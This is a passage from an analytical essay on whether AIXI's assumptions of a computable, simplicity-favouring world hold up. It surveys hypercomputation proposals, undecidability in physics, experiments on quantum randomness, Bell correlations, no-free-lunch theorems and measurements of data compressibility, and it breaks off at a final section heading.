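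AIXI's premise does not exactly match the bold version, because the premise is about probabilities. Copeland and Shagrir report an argument that the bold version is false if some physical system can produce random bits forever, since no program prints the resulting sequence. AIXI's premise allows such a system, just as it allows coin flipping. AIXI therefore needs a probabilistic form of the bold version, in which a program can compute the probabilities of whatever an observer might see.

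A computable law can also produce an uncomputable record if its starting conditions are uncomputable. Copeland and Shagrir count a law as computable if a program can calculate the result to any desired accuracy from sufficiently accurate inputs. Addition qualifies even when both numbers have uncomputable digits, because the first eleven digits of each are enough for about ten digits of the sum. If the angle of a pointer on a dial doubles at every step, and an observer records only which half of the dial the pointer is in, the record gives the binary digits of the starting angle, one per step. The law is easy to compute, but if the starting angle is an uncomputable number, no program can print the record. An observer who does not know the starting angle can do no better than give each half a probability of 1/2, which is a computable forecast. Chaotic systems behave similarly, because small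 errors in estimates of their starting state keep growing.

Legg and Hutter defend the computability premise by pointing out that standard physics contains no law with uncomputable probabilities. Quantum and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute, but only because the calculations take so much time and memory. A quantum computer may be faster than an ordinary one, but a Turing machine could eventually compute anything it can. Copeland and Shagrir agree that there is no decisive evidence against the bold version if the universe is deterministic, but they conclude that nobody knows whether any of the three versions is true.

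The two pairs of authors disagree less about the evidence than about what to conclude from a lack of counterexamples. In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel wrote that there was no evidence that quantum theory is computable, which is the reverse of Legg and Hutter's point. A lack of counterexamples supports the premise only to the extent that physicists would probably have found one by now if the world were uncomputable. They might have missed one, because they look for equations they can solve and tend to treat whatever is left over as noise.

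The success of computable laws is better evidence, but mainly for the weaker claim that computable methods predict a great deal. It does not show that the exact probabilities are computable. Legg and Hutter themselves fall back on the weaker claim when they say that, even in an uncomputable universe, a computable approximation would be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations.

### Relativistic computers

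The best-known design for a machine that would do what no Turing machine can relies on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which clocks on different paths can run at very different rates. In some solutions of the theory's equations, the difference is infinite, so one traveller's entire endless history lies in the past of a single moment in another traveller's life. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) precisely defines these solutions, which physicists call Malament–Hogarth spacetimes.

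Gábor Etesi and István Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, looked for such a machine near a rotating black hole. Copeland and Shagrir describe the computation, and *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes the journey:

1. An observer gives a computer a program and writes down 0, for "never stops".
2. The computer stays in a stable orbit around the black hole and runs the program, for ever if necessary.
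3. The observer falls through the black hole's outer horizon towards an inner one. By the observer's own clock this takes a limited time, say an hour, although the computer's entire future fits into that hour.
4. If the program stops, the computer sends a signal, and the observer changes the 0 to a 1.
5. At the end of the hour the record is correct in either case, because any signal the computer ever sends has arrived by then.

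The observer has thus solved the halting problem for that program.

John Earman and John Norton objected in 1993 that the signal might destroy the observer. Light that the computer sends over an unlimited time has to arrive within an hour, so its frequency and the energy of each photon rise without limit towards the end of the hour. A program that stops later therefore produces a signal with more energy per photon. Németi and others have since proposed solutions, which remain controversial. An endless computation may also need unlimited memory, and therefore unlimited matter and energy, which seems to conflict with basic principles of quantum gravity. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* adds that most widely accepted models of quantum gravity make space and time granular, though it also cites experimental evidence against such granularity.

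A more general obstacle is Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture. It says, roughly, that in physically realistic spacetimes, complete information about the universe at one time determines everything that happens later. This is not true in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) works out the connection between the conjecture and these spacetimes. If the conjecture is true in a form that covers rotating black holes, the machine is impossible.

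Even a working machine would not refute AIXI's premise in a single trip, because any finite list of answers is computable. Its answers would also be hard to check unless the computer's signal reported the number of steps, as the halting-time box does. The proposal does show that general relativity alone does not guarantee a computable world. Any guarantee would have to come from facts about memory, quantum gravity and the inside of black holes that physicists do not yet know.

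### The wave equation

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that the wave equation, which describes sound and light, can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable later one.

Their example uses the fact that a wave can focus. Suppose a wave in three dimensions starts at rest with height f, and f depends only on the distance r from a centre. If the wave travels at speed 1, its height at the centre at time t is

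u(0, t) = f(t) + t · f′(t)

where f′ is the slope of f. The later height therefore depends on how steep the wave was at the start as well as on how high it was, and a wave can be steep without being high.

*On Measurement and Computation* (2011) describes how Pour-El and Richards build their starting state from an uncomputable number. In a simplified version, someone runs all programs in parallel and notes the number a(i) of the i-th program to stop. For each i they add to the wave a tiny ripple at distance 1 from the centre. The ripple's height is at most 2^(−i), but its slope at distance 1 is 2^(−a(i)). The heights shrink so fast that the first fifty ripples determine f to about fifteen decimal places, so f is computable. At time 1, however, the slopes add up at the centre to

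2^(−a(1)) + 2^(−a(2)) + 2^(−a(3)) + …

The n-th binary digit of this number is 1 if and only if program n stops, so no program can compute the number. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives a similar example in which the wave has an uncomputable height at a computable place and time.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved in 2002 that a program can compute the later wave if it receives the slopes of the starting wave as well as the heights, both to any required accuracy. In Pour-El and Richards's example, the heights are computable but the slopes are not, so the starting wave already contains uncomputable information.

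This seems physically right, because a wave's energy depends on its slopes. Two waves with nearly the same heights can have very different energies if one of them is covered in fine ripples. Pour-El and Richards's own general theorem, which *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* applies to the wave equation, supports this. For a large class of linear processes, computable inputs always give computable outputs exactly when the process is bounded, meaning that a change in the input causes at most a proportional change in the output. The wave equation is unbounded if we compare waves by height alone, but bounded if we compare them by energy, because waves conserve energy. *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) also proves that a program can solve certain wave problems with boundaries if the derivatives of the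 starting state stay within fixed limits.

The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied, more practically, that such a complicated starting state would hardly arise naturally and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. In the simplified version above, with distances in metres, the 34th ripple would be narrower than an atom, and at that scale the wave equation no longer describes sound in air or waves in water. Pitowsky still thought the example showed that the laws of physics need not preserve computability. The example is a reason not to infer from a simple equation that the environment is computable, as AIXI assumes, but it is not evidence that any real wave is uncomputable.

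### Undecidable questions about physical systems

Other results concern systems that a program can simulate but about which some questions are undecidable. The halting problem is the clearest case. A program can simulate each step of a universal Turing machine, but no program can determine, for every input, whether the machine will halt. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle bouncing between mirrors whose path imitates such a machine. It is therefore undecidable whether the particle ever enters a certain region, even though the law of reflection is simple.

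Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that a central question about materials, whether they are "gapped" or "gapless", is also undecidable. A quantum system is gapped if there is a definite step up from its lowest possible energy to the next energy level, and gapless if the energies above the lowest one form a continuous range. The difference strongly affects a material's properties. Cubitt and colleagues found a way to translate any program into a description of how neighbouring atoms interact on a flat lattice, so that whether the lattice has a gap depends on whether the program stops. Any general method for finding gaps would therefore solve the halting problem.

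The theorem concerns lattices of unlimited size. For a finite lattice, a program can calculate the energy levels to any accuracy, given enough time. A 5-by-5 lattice of atoms with two states each has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, joint states, and its energies can be calculated from a finite table of numbers. No program can compute in general how the energies behave as the lattice grows. As Copeland and Shagrir report, a lattice may switch from gapless to gapped at some enormous size, and that size is uncomputable. A physicist who measured ever larger samples could therefore never be sure of having seen the final behaviour.

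This is a serious challenge to the super-bold version, though Cubitt and colleagues admit that their model is highly artificial. It does not affect the bold version or AIXI's premise, because the probabilities for every measurement on every finite sample are computable. Copeland and Shagrir cite a similar result by Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin, who showed that no program can decide in general whether certain sequences of outcomes can never occur in repeated quantum measurements. A program can still calculate the probability of any particular finite sequence.

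In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) use undecidability to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that no purely algorithmic theory can describe the whole of reality and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. They treat a final theory of physics as a set of axioms from which an algorithm derives the facts, and rely on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

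*Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a published comment on this argument, names in its title the distinction that seems to defeat the argument. A simulation has to execute the laws, producing each state from the one before, but it does not have to prove every true statement about the states it will produce. Any laptop can run John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, yet no program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. If the argument from undecidability were valid, it would show that nobody can simulate the Game of Life. To count against AIXI's premise, the unprovable statements would have to include one about the probability of a specific observation at a specific time, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect that.

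### Tests of quantum random sequences

Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many measurements, so it has become the standard example of physical randomness. In a typical quantum random number generator, a photon meets a half-silvered mirror and triggers one of two detectors, which stand for 0 and 1. If each bit is a fair coin flip, an infinite sequence of these bits is uncomputable with probability one.

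*Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* (2012), by the computer scientist Cristian Calude and several colleagues, argues for the stronger claim that certain quantum measurements, when repeated, are certain to give an uncomputable sequence of results. The proof uses the Kochen–Specker theorem, which implies that some quantum measurements cannot have results that were fixed in advance independently of what else one measures. It also assumes that if repeated measurements gave a computable sequence, the results would have been fixed in advance. Together, these imply that the sequence is uncomputable. The conclusion depends mostly on the added assumption. A fair coin could in principle land heads for ever without anything having fixed the results, although the probability of this is zero.

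Several groups have tried to find the difference in data. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) compared ten strings of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) bits from each of five sources. Two were quantum devices, the commercial generator Quantis and one built in Vienna. The other three were the random number routines in the programs Maple and Mathematica, and the binary digits of π. These three are computable, so a short program could print all their bits.

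The researchers ran five tests. Two of them, one based on the entropy of the strings and the other on a method for recognising prime numbers, found no significant differences between the sources. A test for repeated bytes separated Quantis from some of the other sources. The clearest differences came from a test of whether all short blocks of bits appear equally often, and from a random walk that moves up for each 1 and down for each 0. The table gives the average distance between the highest and lowest points of the walk.

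| Source | Average range of the walk |
|---|---|
| Quantis (quantum) | 211,300 |
| Vienna (quantum) | 152,900 |
| Maple | 125,300 |
| Mathematica | 96,450 |
| Digits of π | 82,120 |

The quantum devices behaved less like fair coins than the software did, although Calude and colleagues count the wider range of the quantum walks as a sign of better randomness. The expected range after n flips of a fair coin is about √(8n/π), or 105,000 for strings of this length, and an average over ten strings would typically differ from that by about 10,000 through chance. The computable sources are all within about two and a half times that distance of the fair-coin value. Of the quantum devices, Vienna is almost five times that distance away and Quantis more than ten times. A device that produced one of the two symbols 50.002% of the time would give a range close to that of Quantis.

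The test of short blocks leads to the same conclusion. The quantum strings were 3.5 to 8 times as uneven as the computable ones, and the two quantum devices differed significantly from each other. Both results are signs of small hardware faults. They are not evidence about computability, because a program can easily simulate a slightly biased coin.

In *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018), Abbott, Calude and colleagues took more care to separate the two. They used 80 strings of 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits from each of six sources: the digits of π, four software generators and a quantum device based on a superconducting circuit with three states. They lowered the p-value threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005, because many comparisons produce some false alarms.

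The main tests use the strings to look for composite (non-prime) numbers. The Solovay–Strassen method tests a number n by choosing numbers i between 1 and n − 1 and doing a quick calculation with each. The result is never "composite" if n is prime, but it is "composite" for at least half of the possible values of i if n is composite. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that choices taken from a long enough string of nearly maximal Kolmogorov complexity always give the correct result. The output of a software generator has low complexity, so the theorem does not guarantee correct results when the choices come from one.

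Abbott and colleagues ran four tests of this kind:

- The first counted how many choices were needed to expose all 246,683 composite numbers of a particularly deceptive kind with up to 16 digits. It found no significant differences between the sources.
- The second counted the bits used, and the quantum strings did better than most of the others. The researchers then swapped all the 0s and 1s. This cannot affect whether a sequence is computable, but it reverses any bias. The quantum strings now did worse by about the same amount, so the difference came from bias.
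- The third used the choices that appear in Chaitin and Schwartz's theorem and found no significant differences.
- The fourth counted wrong verdicts on the ten odd composite numbers below 50. The quantum strings differed from three of the software generators, but the difference disappeared after the swap.

The researchers call the fourth result ambiguous and report no conclusive evidence of incomputability. The tests also have a basic weakness, because the theorem guarantees that highly complex strings succeed but does not imply that simple strings fail, and the software strings did well too.

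In *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023) nevertheless claim to be the first to show that a quantum experiment is incomputable. They repeated the fourth test with ten strings of 2³² bits from each of three sources. An improved quantum device gave an average of 536 wrong verdicts on 9, compared with 266 and 260 for two software generators. For 15, the averages were 132, 60 and 58. The difference in the overall count had a p-value of 0.0047, just below the threshold of 0.005.

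Counting more wrong verdicts as an advantage is odd, because Chaitin and Schwartz proved that sufficiently random strings give none. Agüero Trejo and colleagues argue that a better source produces more varied choices and so has more chances to hit the rare failures. But the results for the number 9 have a simpler possible explanation. The test splits the string into groups of three bits and turns each group into a choice from 1 to 8. Only the choices 1 and 8, which come from the groups 000 and 111, fail to show that 9 is composite. A wrong verdict therefore requires about a dozen groups in a row that are each 000 or 111. In fair bits, a quarter of the groups are 000 or 111. Raising that share to about 26.5% would double the number of wrong verdicts.

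Either a bias or a slight tendency to repeat the previous bit could have this effect. The device identified its three states correctly only 95%, 88% and 78% of the time, so such faults are quite possible. Agüero Trejo and colleagues do not report a check that would rule them out. Swapping the 0s and 1s would not rule them out for the number 9, because it only exchanges 000 and 111. They also mention a 2020 test of two other quantum generators, which found no clear advantage over software.

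Agüero Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind could be decisive, because adding or removing any finite number of bits does not change whether a sequence is computable. Abbott and colleagues illustrate the problem with a box that prints the bits of π from the ten-billionth onwards. Its output is computable but passes all the standard tests of randomness.

### Bell correlations

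Experiments on entangled particles support a more interesting conclusion about computability. Two experimenters in distant laboratories each receive one particle of a pair. In each round they choose settings a and b and obtain results x and y, all of which are 0 or 1. They succeed if x and y differ when both settings are 1, or match otherwise. If each particle carried a fixed answer for each setting, the experimenters could succeed for at most three of the four combinations of settings, or in 75% of rounds with random settings. Quantum theory allows a success rate of (2 + √2)/4, or about 85.4%, and experiments have confirmed that the rate can exceed 75%. The experimenters cannot use this to send messages, because the results in each laboratory on their own look like fair coin flips whatever happens in the other.

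A hidden rule could still determine every result. John Bell's theorem of 1964 implies that such a rule must let the result in one laboratory depend on the setting in the other. Ariel Bendersky and colleagues, in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016), prove that the rule must also be uncomputable if nobody can use the correlations to send messages. If a program could carry out the rule, the experimenters could use this dependence to communicate. They would need to know a limit on the program's running time, but would not need to know the rule in advance.

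*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) illustrates the argument with idealised devices that succeed in every round, which is better than quantum theory allows. If some program printed all the first laboratory's results x, the second experimenter could run it locally. In every round with b = 1, x and y differ exactly when a is 1, so comparing the program's output with y would immediately reveal the distant setting a. If such instant communication is impossible, no such program exists. *Causality* (2016) extends the argument to correlations that laboratories can produce, assuming that the sequences of settings are themselves incompressible.

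The theorem leaves three possibilities: the results are random, they follow an uncomputable rule, or faster-than-light messages are possible in principle. In standard quantum theory, the results are random.

### Why randomness does not affect the premise

None of these results about randomness counts against AIXI's premise, because the probabilities in them are computable. The quantum generators produce their results with probabilities such as 1/2 and 1/4, and a short program can calculate (2 + √2)/4 to any number of digits. The experiments on random sequences could not have refuted the premise. An uncomputable sequence is consistent with it, because a fair coin typically produces one. A program that prints the bits would have been evidence against quantum theory, but it would have shown that the source was computable in an even stronger sense.

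Someone who believes in an uncomputable hidden rule could call the premise false. No experiment of this kind can decide between that view and standard quantum theory, since both fit the same observations. Which view is right would also make no practical difference to a predictor, because the regret bound against the quantum probabilities holds whatever produces the results.

### What would count against the premise

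Evidence that nature is not computable would have to come from observations that match a particular uncomputable pattern. Failures of known laws would not be enough, because any finite set of anomalies fits some computable law, and physicists would reasonably look for that law first. If they never found one, the anomalies would look like noise.

The most direct evidence would be a device that answers questions no program can answer in general. Equations in whole numbers would be more convenient than programs, since no program can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution, yet anyone can check a proposed solution by simple arithmetic. For example, mathematicians did not find three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42 until 2019, after a very large computer search, but checking them takes a moment. The device would receive an equation and return either a solution or the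 word "none". If a small device solved thousands of very hard equations within seconds, and nobody ever found a solution to an equation it had marked "none", ordinary computing would become an unlikely explanation. As with the halting-time box, the device could still be using stored answers or an algorithm that mathematicians have not discovered.

Indirect evidence seems more likely. Physicists might confirm a theory on other grounds and then prove that it gives some observation an uncomputable probability. For the relativistic computer, they would need good reasons to believe that the inner horizon of a real black hole is stable, that an observer there can receive signals and survive, and that unlimited memory is possible. Evidence that a finite region of space can hold only a limited amount of information would count against uncomputable physics, because it would rule out the finite machines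 with unlimited memory that several of these proposals need.

Even a universe with finitely many states in each region could violate the premise if its laws contained an uncomputable constant. Physicists know the strength of the electromagnetic force, for example, to about ten digits. As with the coin whose chance of heads is uncomputable, no measurement could show that the remaining digits are uncomputable, but a predictor would usually lose very little by not knowing them.

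## Measurements of how simple real data are

Even if every source of data is computable, we do not know from physics whether the programs that describe them are mostly short or mostly long. The claim that simple sources are common therefore needs separate evidence, which several research groups have looked for in real data.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show why the frequency of simple sources matters. Consider a rule that labels every input 0 or 1, and a learner that sees the labels of some inputs and has to predict the rest. Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that every learner has the same average accuracy, 50%, if all possible rules are equally likely and only inputs that the learner has not seen count towards its score.

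The Boolean functions of two bits are a small example. There are sixteen, because each of the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 can have the label 0 or 1. Suppose a learner sees that 00, 01 and 10 all have the label 0. Two functions fit these data: the one that is always 0, and AND, which is 1 only for the input 11. Both are equally likely, so any prediction for 11 is right half the time. Any other labels for the first three inputs also leave two functions, which disagree about 11. A learner that prefers simple functions therefore does no better on average than one that prefers complicated functions or ignores the data.

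Both conditions are necessary. If the inputs already seen also counted, a learner that memorised their labels would average 87.5%, while one that guessed every label would average 50%. If some targets were more likely than others, learners could also differ on the unseen input. Suppose the target is one of the two constant functions half the time, and any of the sixteen functions with equal probability otherwise. After three 0s, the constant 0 function is nine times as likely as AND, so predicting 0 is right 90% of the time. Over all targets, a learner that predicts the same label again after three equal labels is right 75% of the time, and one that predicts the opposite label is right only 25% of the time.

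Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, stress that it is a strong assumption that all targets are equally likely. Someone who accepts it must give a 0 a probability of one half even after a million 1s in a row. According to another no-free-lunch theorem, which makes no assumption about how likely the targets are, for every learner there is a target on which it does badly and some other learner does perfectly. This is a problem in practice only if such targets come up. Sterkenburg adds that the exact results depend on how one defines the learning problem and success, and that some learners have a general advantage under weak enough definitions.

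Whether a simplicity prior is adequate therefore depends partly on which targets occur. A weak claim in its favour is that real targets are not spread evenly over all the possibilities. A much stronger claim, which the universal prior assumes, is that a source becomes about half as likely with each bit added to its shortest program. Most available measurements bear only on the weak claim.

### Compressing datasets

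Compression can test whether a dataset is a random draw from all possible files of its size, because such a draw almost never has a much shorter description. Goldblum and colleagues applied the standard compression program bzip2 to a collection of Amazon reviews and to LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Including the program needed to decompress them, the compressed reviews took up 393.2 megabytes and the compressed recordings 8.36 gigabytes. If the reviews were a random draw, the probability of compressing them this far would be less than 10^(−1,292,913,987), and the corresponding probability for the recordings would be even smaller.

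Some of this compression comes from uneven symbol frequencies rather than patterns. English text uses the letter e far more often than z, so even scrambled text is compressible. Goldblum and colleagues therefore shuffled the data and compressed them again. The reviews now took 836.7 megabytes, more than twice as much as before, but the recordings took 9.69 gigabytes, only 16% more. So bzip2 had exploited a great deal of structure in the order of the text but fairly little in the order of the sound.

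The no-free-lunch theorems are about labels rather than inputs, so Goldblum and colleagues also compressed labels. A trained neural network assigns a probability to each possible label, and its total log loss is the number of bits needed to record the correct labels for someone who already has the inputs and the network. To this number, they added the compressed size of the network and about 2.5 kilobytes of code. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two datasets of small images, the sum was well below the number of bits needed to record the labels directly.

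They also proved that this almost never happens with random labels. On a million coin-flip labels, a classifier that saves 100,000 bits almost certainly takes about 100,000 bits to describe, so there is no net saving. The results therefore rule out a uniform distribution over targets for these datasets. But they do not support the universal prior's particular weights, since a prior that multiplied the weights of the simplest hypotheses by 2^(−100) would pass the same tests.

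### Text, images and sound

Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, compress data much better than programs like bzip2. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor whose output is almost exactly as long as the predictor's total log loss. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) applied it to one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, patches of greyscale photographs and recorded speech, with random data for comparison. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the size of the compressor.

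| Compressor | Text | Speech | Images | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 36.4 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 228.2 | 215.8 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 8.9 | 23.1 | 53.4 | 103.2 |

The larger model Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for the specialised image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The figures for text have hardly changed since. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives about 33% for gzip and 10% for language models on text similar to their training data.

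A program that prints the data would have to include the model, so these percentages are not upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 takes 14 gigabytes, and including them raises its result for text from 8.9% to 1,408.9%. The small network's result rises only to 17.7%, still better than LZMA2. Counting the program that trains a model, instead of the model's parameters, usually gives a shorter total, but decompressing the data then requires repeating the training.

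The small network also shows how much such measurements depend on the compressor. It compresses text better than LZMA2, but more than doubles the size of the images and speech. Someone who measured complexity with this network alone would conclude that photographs are about as complex as random data.

How much a recording can be compressed also depends on its precision. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, trained networks directly on sound, which is stored as a series of numbers called samples. With 8 bits per sample, a network compressed piano recordings of Beethoven by a factor of 7.94. A single network compressed the same commercial music by a factor of 3.4 at 8 bits per sample, but only 1.78 at 16 bits and 1.49 at 24 bits.

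After compression, each sample took about 2.4 bits at 8-bit precision, 9.0 at 16-bit and 16.1 at 24-bit. The first 8 extra bits of precision added 6.6 bits to the compressed sample and the next 8 added 7.1, so the extra bits were almost incompressible. Long and colleagues suggest that the last bits of the 24-bit samples are partly inaudible noise. FLAC compressed the 24-bit music slightly better than their network did. Recorded music can therefore seem fairly simple or mostly random, depending on the precision of the measurement.

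A simplicity prior is about the sources of data rather than the data themselves, so noise of this kind is not evidence against it. A fair coin is one of the simplest sources, even though its flips are incompressible. The length of a compressed file reflects both the length of the rule behind the data and the random detail that the rule does not determine, but only the rule's length matters for the prior. No general method can separate the two, because a short program may generate what looks like noise.

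### Short patterns and small machines

A more direct approach is to compare real data with the output of randomly chosen programs. Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, did this for short patterns of bits. They took 2,000 machines of each of three types:

- Turing machines with three states;
- cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours;
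- tag systems, which remove symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end.

They counted how often each pattern of four to seven bits appeared in the machines' output. They then did the same for 100 human genes, 100 files from a hard drive and black-and-white versions of random images from the web. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sources rank the patterns in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A pattern's complexity was in effect its rank in the machines' output.

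For four-bit patterns, the correlations between real sources and machines ranged from 0.04 to 0.52, with the highest between genes and tag systems. No correlation exceeded 0.27 for six bits or 0.15 for seven. For five bits, the same table gives both 0.60 and 0.24 as the correlation between images and cellular automata. Zenil and Delahaye call the agreement partial, but conclude that the physical world is statistically similar to the simulated one. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) had already suggested that such similarities support the view that nature performs computations.

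This conclusion seems too strong. The rankings from different machines hardly agree. For four-bit patterns, the tag-system ranking has a correlation of only 0.04 with the Turing-machine ranking and 0.02 with the cellular-automaton ranking. The real data therefore have no single "algorithmic" ranking to match. For strings this short, the choice of machine can affect the ranking more than everything else does.

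In the output of the cellular automata, 1010 and 0101 are the most common patterns after 1111 and 0000, as one would expect if simple patterns are common. In the hard-drive files, 1111 and 0000 are also the most common, but 1010 and 0101 are the least common. A random source with a slight tendency to repeat the previous bit would have the same most and least common patterns. The ranking in the files may therefore reflect only a tendency for neighbouring bits to be alike, from which we could infer little about programs.

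### Simple outputs from random inputs

There is also a theoretical reason to expect simple patterns to be common. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain it with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing at random on M keys produces a given string of 1,000 digits with probability M^(−1,000). But if a computer runs what the monkey types, the 21-character program `print "01" 500 times;` produces 0101… to a thousand digits, so that string's probability is at least M^(−21).

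Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, extended this idea to maps that are not programming languages. In the folding of RNA, for example, the input is a sequence of chemical letters and the output is the shape into which the molecule folds. They propose that random inputs produce an output x with a probability of at most roughly

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

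Here K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, made by counting the distinct patterns that a Lempel–Ziv compression method finds in x. The constants a and b depend on the map.

Anyone who knows the map can calculate the probability P(x) of every output x and give that output a code of about −log₂ P(x) bits. A likely output then has a short code, so it is simple for someone who knows the map. If the map is also simple, the output is simple for everyone, so the argument requires a simple map. Dingle and colleagues also require that the map be nonlinear, that it have many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and that few of the outputs be like the digits of π, whose simplicity a compressor does not detect.

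They tested the formula on four main systems.

| System | Inputs tried | Output | Constant a | Share of outputs that half the inputs produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding of RNA with 55 letters | 20,000 random sequences | Pattern of bonds | 0.32 | Under 0.1% |
| Equations for a daily biological rhythm | 1 million random settings | Rises and falls of a concentration | 0.31 | 2% |
| Model of prices and interest rates | 1 million random paths | Times above and below a fixed level | 0.60 | 0.6% |
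| Rules for drawing plants | All rules of up to 9 symbols | Branching shape | 0.13 | 3% |

In all four, the most common outputs were simple, and each complex output was rare. The formula gives only an upper bound on probability, so simple outputs can also be rare, and many are. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, a later study of smaller systems, shows that these rare simple outputs come from unusually simple inputs.

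This bound differs from the universal prior, in which ten more bits of program length reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 1,024. With a = 0.32, ten more units of K̃ reduce the bound by a factor of about 9, though the two scales are not directly comparable because K̃ comes from one particular compressor. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) lists further differences from the theorem about universal machines, including the many simple outputs with probabilities far below 2^(−K(x)).

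A fifth system used a complex map. Dingle and colleagues multiplied random strings of 32 bits by a table of 1,024 randomly chosen numbers, each 1 or −1, and recorded whether each result was negative. Under 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, so the map was strongly biased, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones.

Simple outputs are therefore common if the map is simple. To infer that data in nature are simple, one must assume that most natural processes are simple maps, which is close to what a defender of the simplicity prior wants to establish. Dingle and colleagues say it is an open question how many patterns in science come from such maps. Their tests cannot settle this, because all the systems they tested are computer models that people wrote down in a short form.

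### Biological forms

Johnston and colleagues looked for the same effect in living things. Many proteins work in groups that assemble themselves. The researchers analysed 34,287 of these groups from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, and measured each group's complexity by counting the different kinds of contact surface it needs. Among groups of six proteins, the most common arrangements needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetrical.

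Natural selection might favour symmetry for its own sake, so to rule this out, researchers simulated evolution with shapes made of sixteen square tiles and gave every such shape the same fitness. Of the 13,079,255 possible shapes, only 17 belong to the two most symmetrical classes, but these made up about 30% of the outcomes. Many more genomes encode a symmetrical shape than an irregular one, so random mutations find symmetrical shapes sooner.

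They also compared natural RNA with random RNA. The 40,554 natural sequences of 30 letters in a database fold into 17,603 of about 3 million possible structures. The frequencies of these structures in nature had a correlation of 0.71 with those expected from random sequences. For 932 sequences of 100 letters, with a much coarser classification of shapes, the correlation was 0.92. In both comparisons, simpler structures were more common.

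This is better evidence than computer models alone provide, because it includes frequencies from nature. But it covers only particular molecules, and the same folding software predicted the structures of both the natural and the random RNA. Johnston and colleagues expect less bias in traits that many genes influence. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds a bias towards simplicity in a computer model of body shapes, but says that clear evidence from the development of real bodies will be harder to obtain. The studies also measure complexity differently, by contact surfaces for proteins and by compression for RNA, so they do not test a single prior.

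### The data that people keep

All these datasets have a selection problem, because people rarely store data without a reason. They keep photographs of recognisable things and delete blurred ones. Audiobook companies record in quiet rooms. The Protein Data Bank contains only structures that researchers chose to study and managed to determine. If only 1% of all possible recordings had a pattern, and people kept half of those but only one in 10,000 of the others, about 98% of the archived recordings would have a pattern.

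Zenil and Delahaye point out that genes may be a biased sample of DNA, since scientists define them by their function, but report that the results stayed the same when they sampled pieces of genes. Johnston and colleagues argue that artificial biases would be unlikely to produce such similar results across different databases and lengths of RNA. The similarity makes an accident in one database a less likely explanation, but databases can share a bias if their contributors look for the same kinds of molecule.

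Goldblum and colleagues reply instead that it does not matter if a learner fails on problems nobody wants to solve. This is a good reason to favour simplicity when choosing methods, because the datasets people keep are roughly the ones on which they want learners to succeed. It does not support the claim that simple hypotheses are more often true in the world at large. An agent such as AIXI also receives whatever its sensors record, including data that people would not have kept.

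Selection of data makes the world look simpler than it is, while compressors make it look more complex, because they give only upper bounds on complexity. Nobody knows the size of either error. A fairer test would place sensors at random times and places, keep everything they recorded, and fix the precision and the code in advance. The result would still depend on those choices, but nobody could have made them to suit the data.

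### Dominitz and Manski's objection

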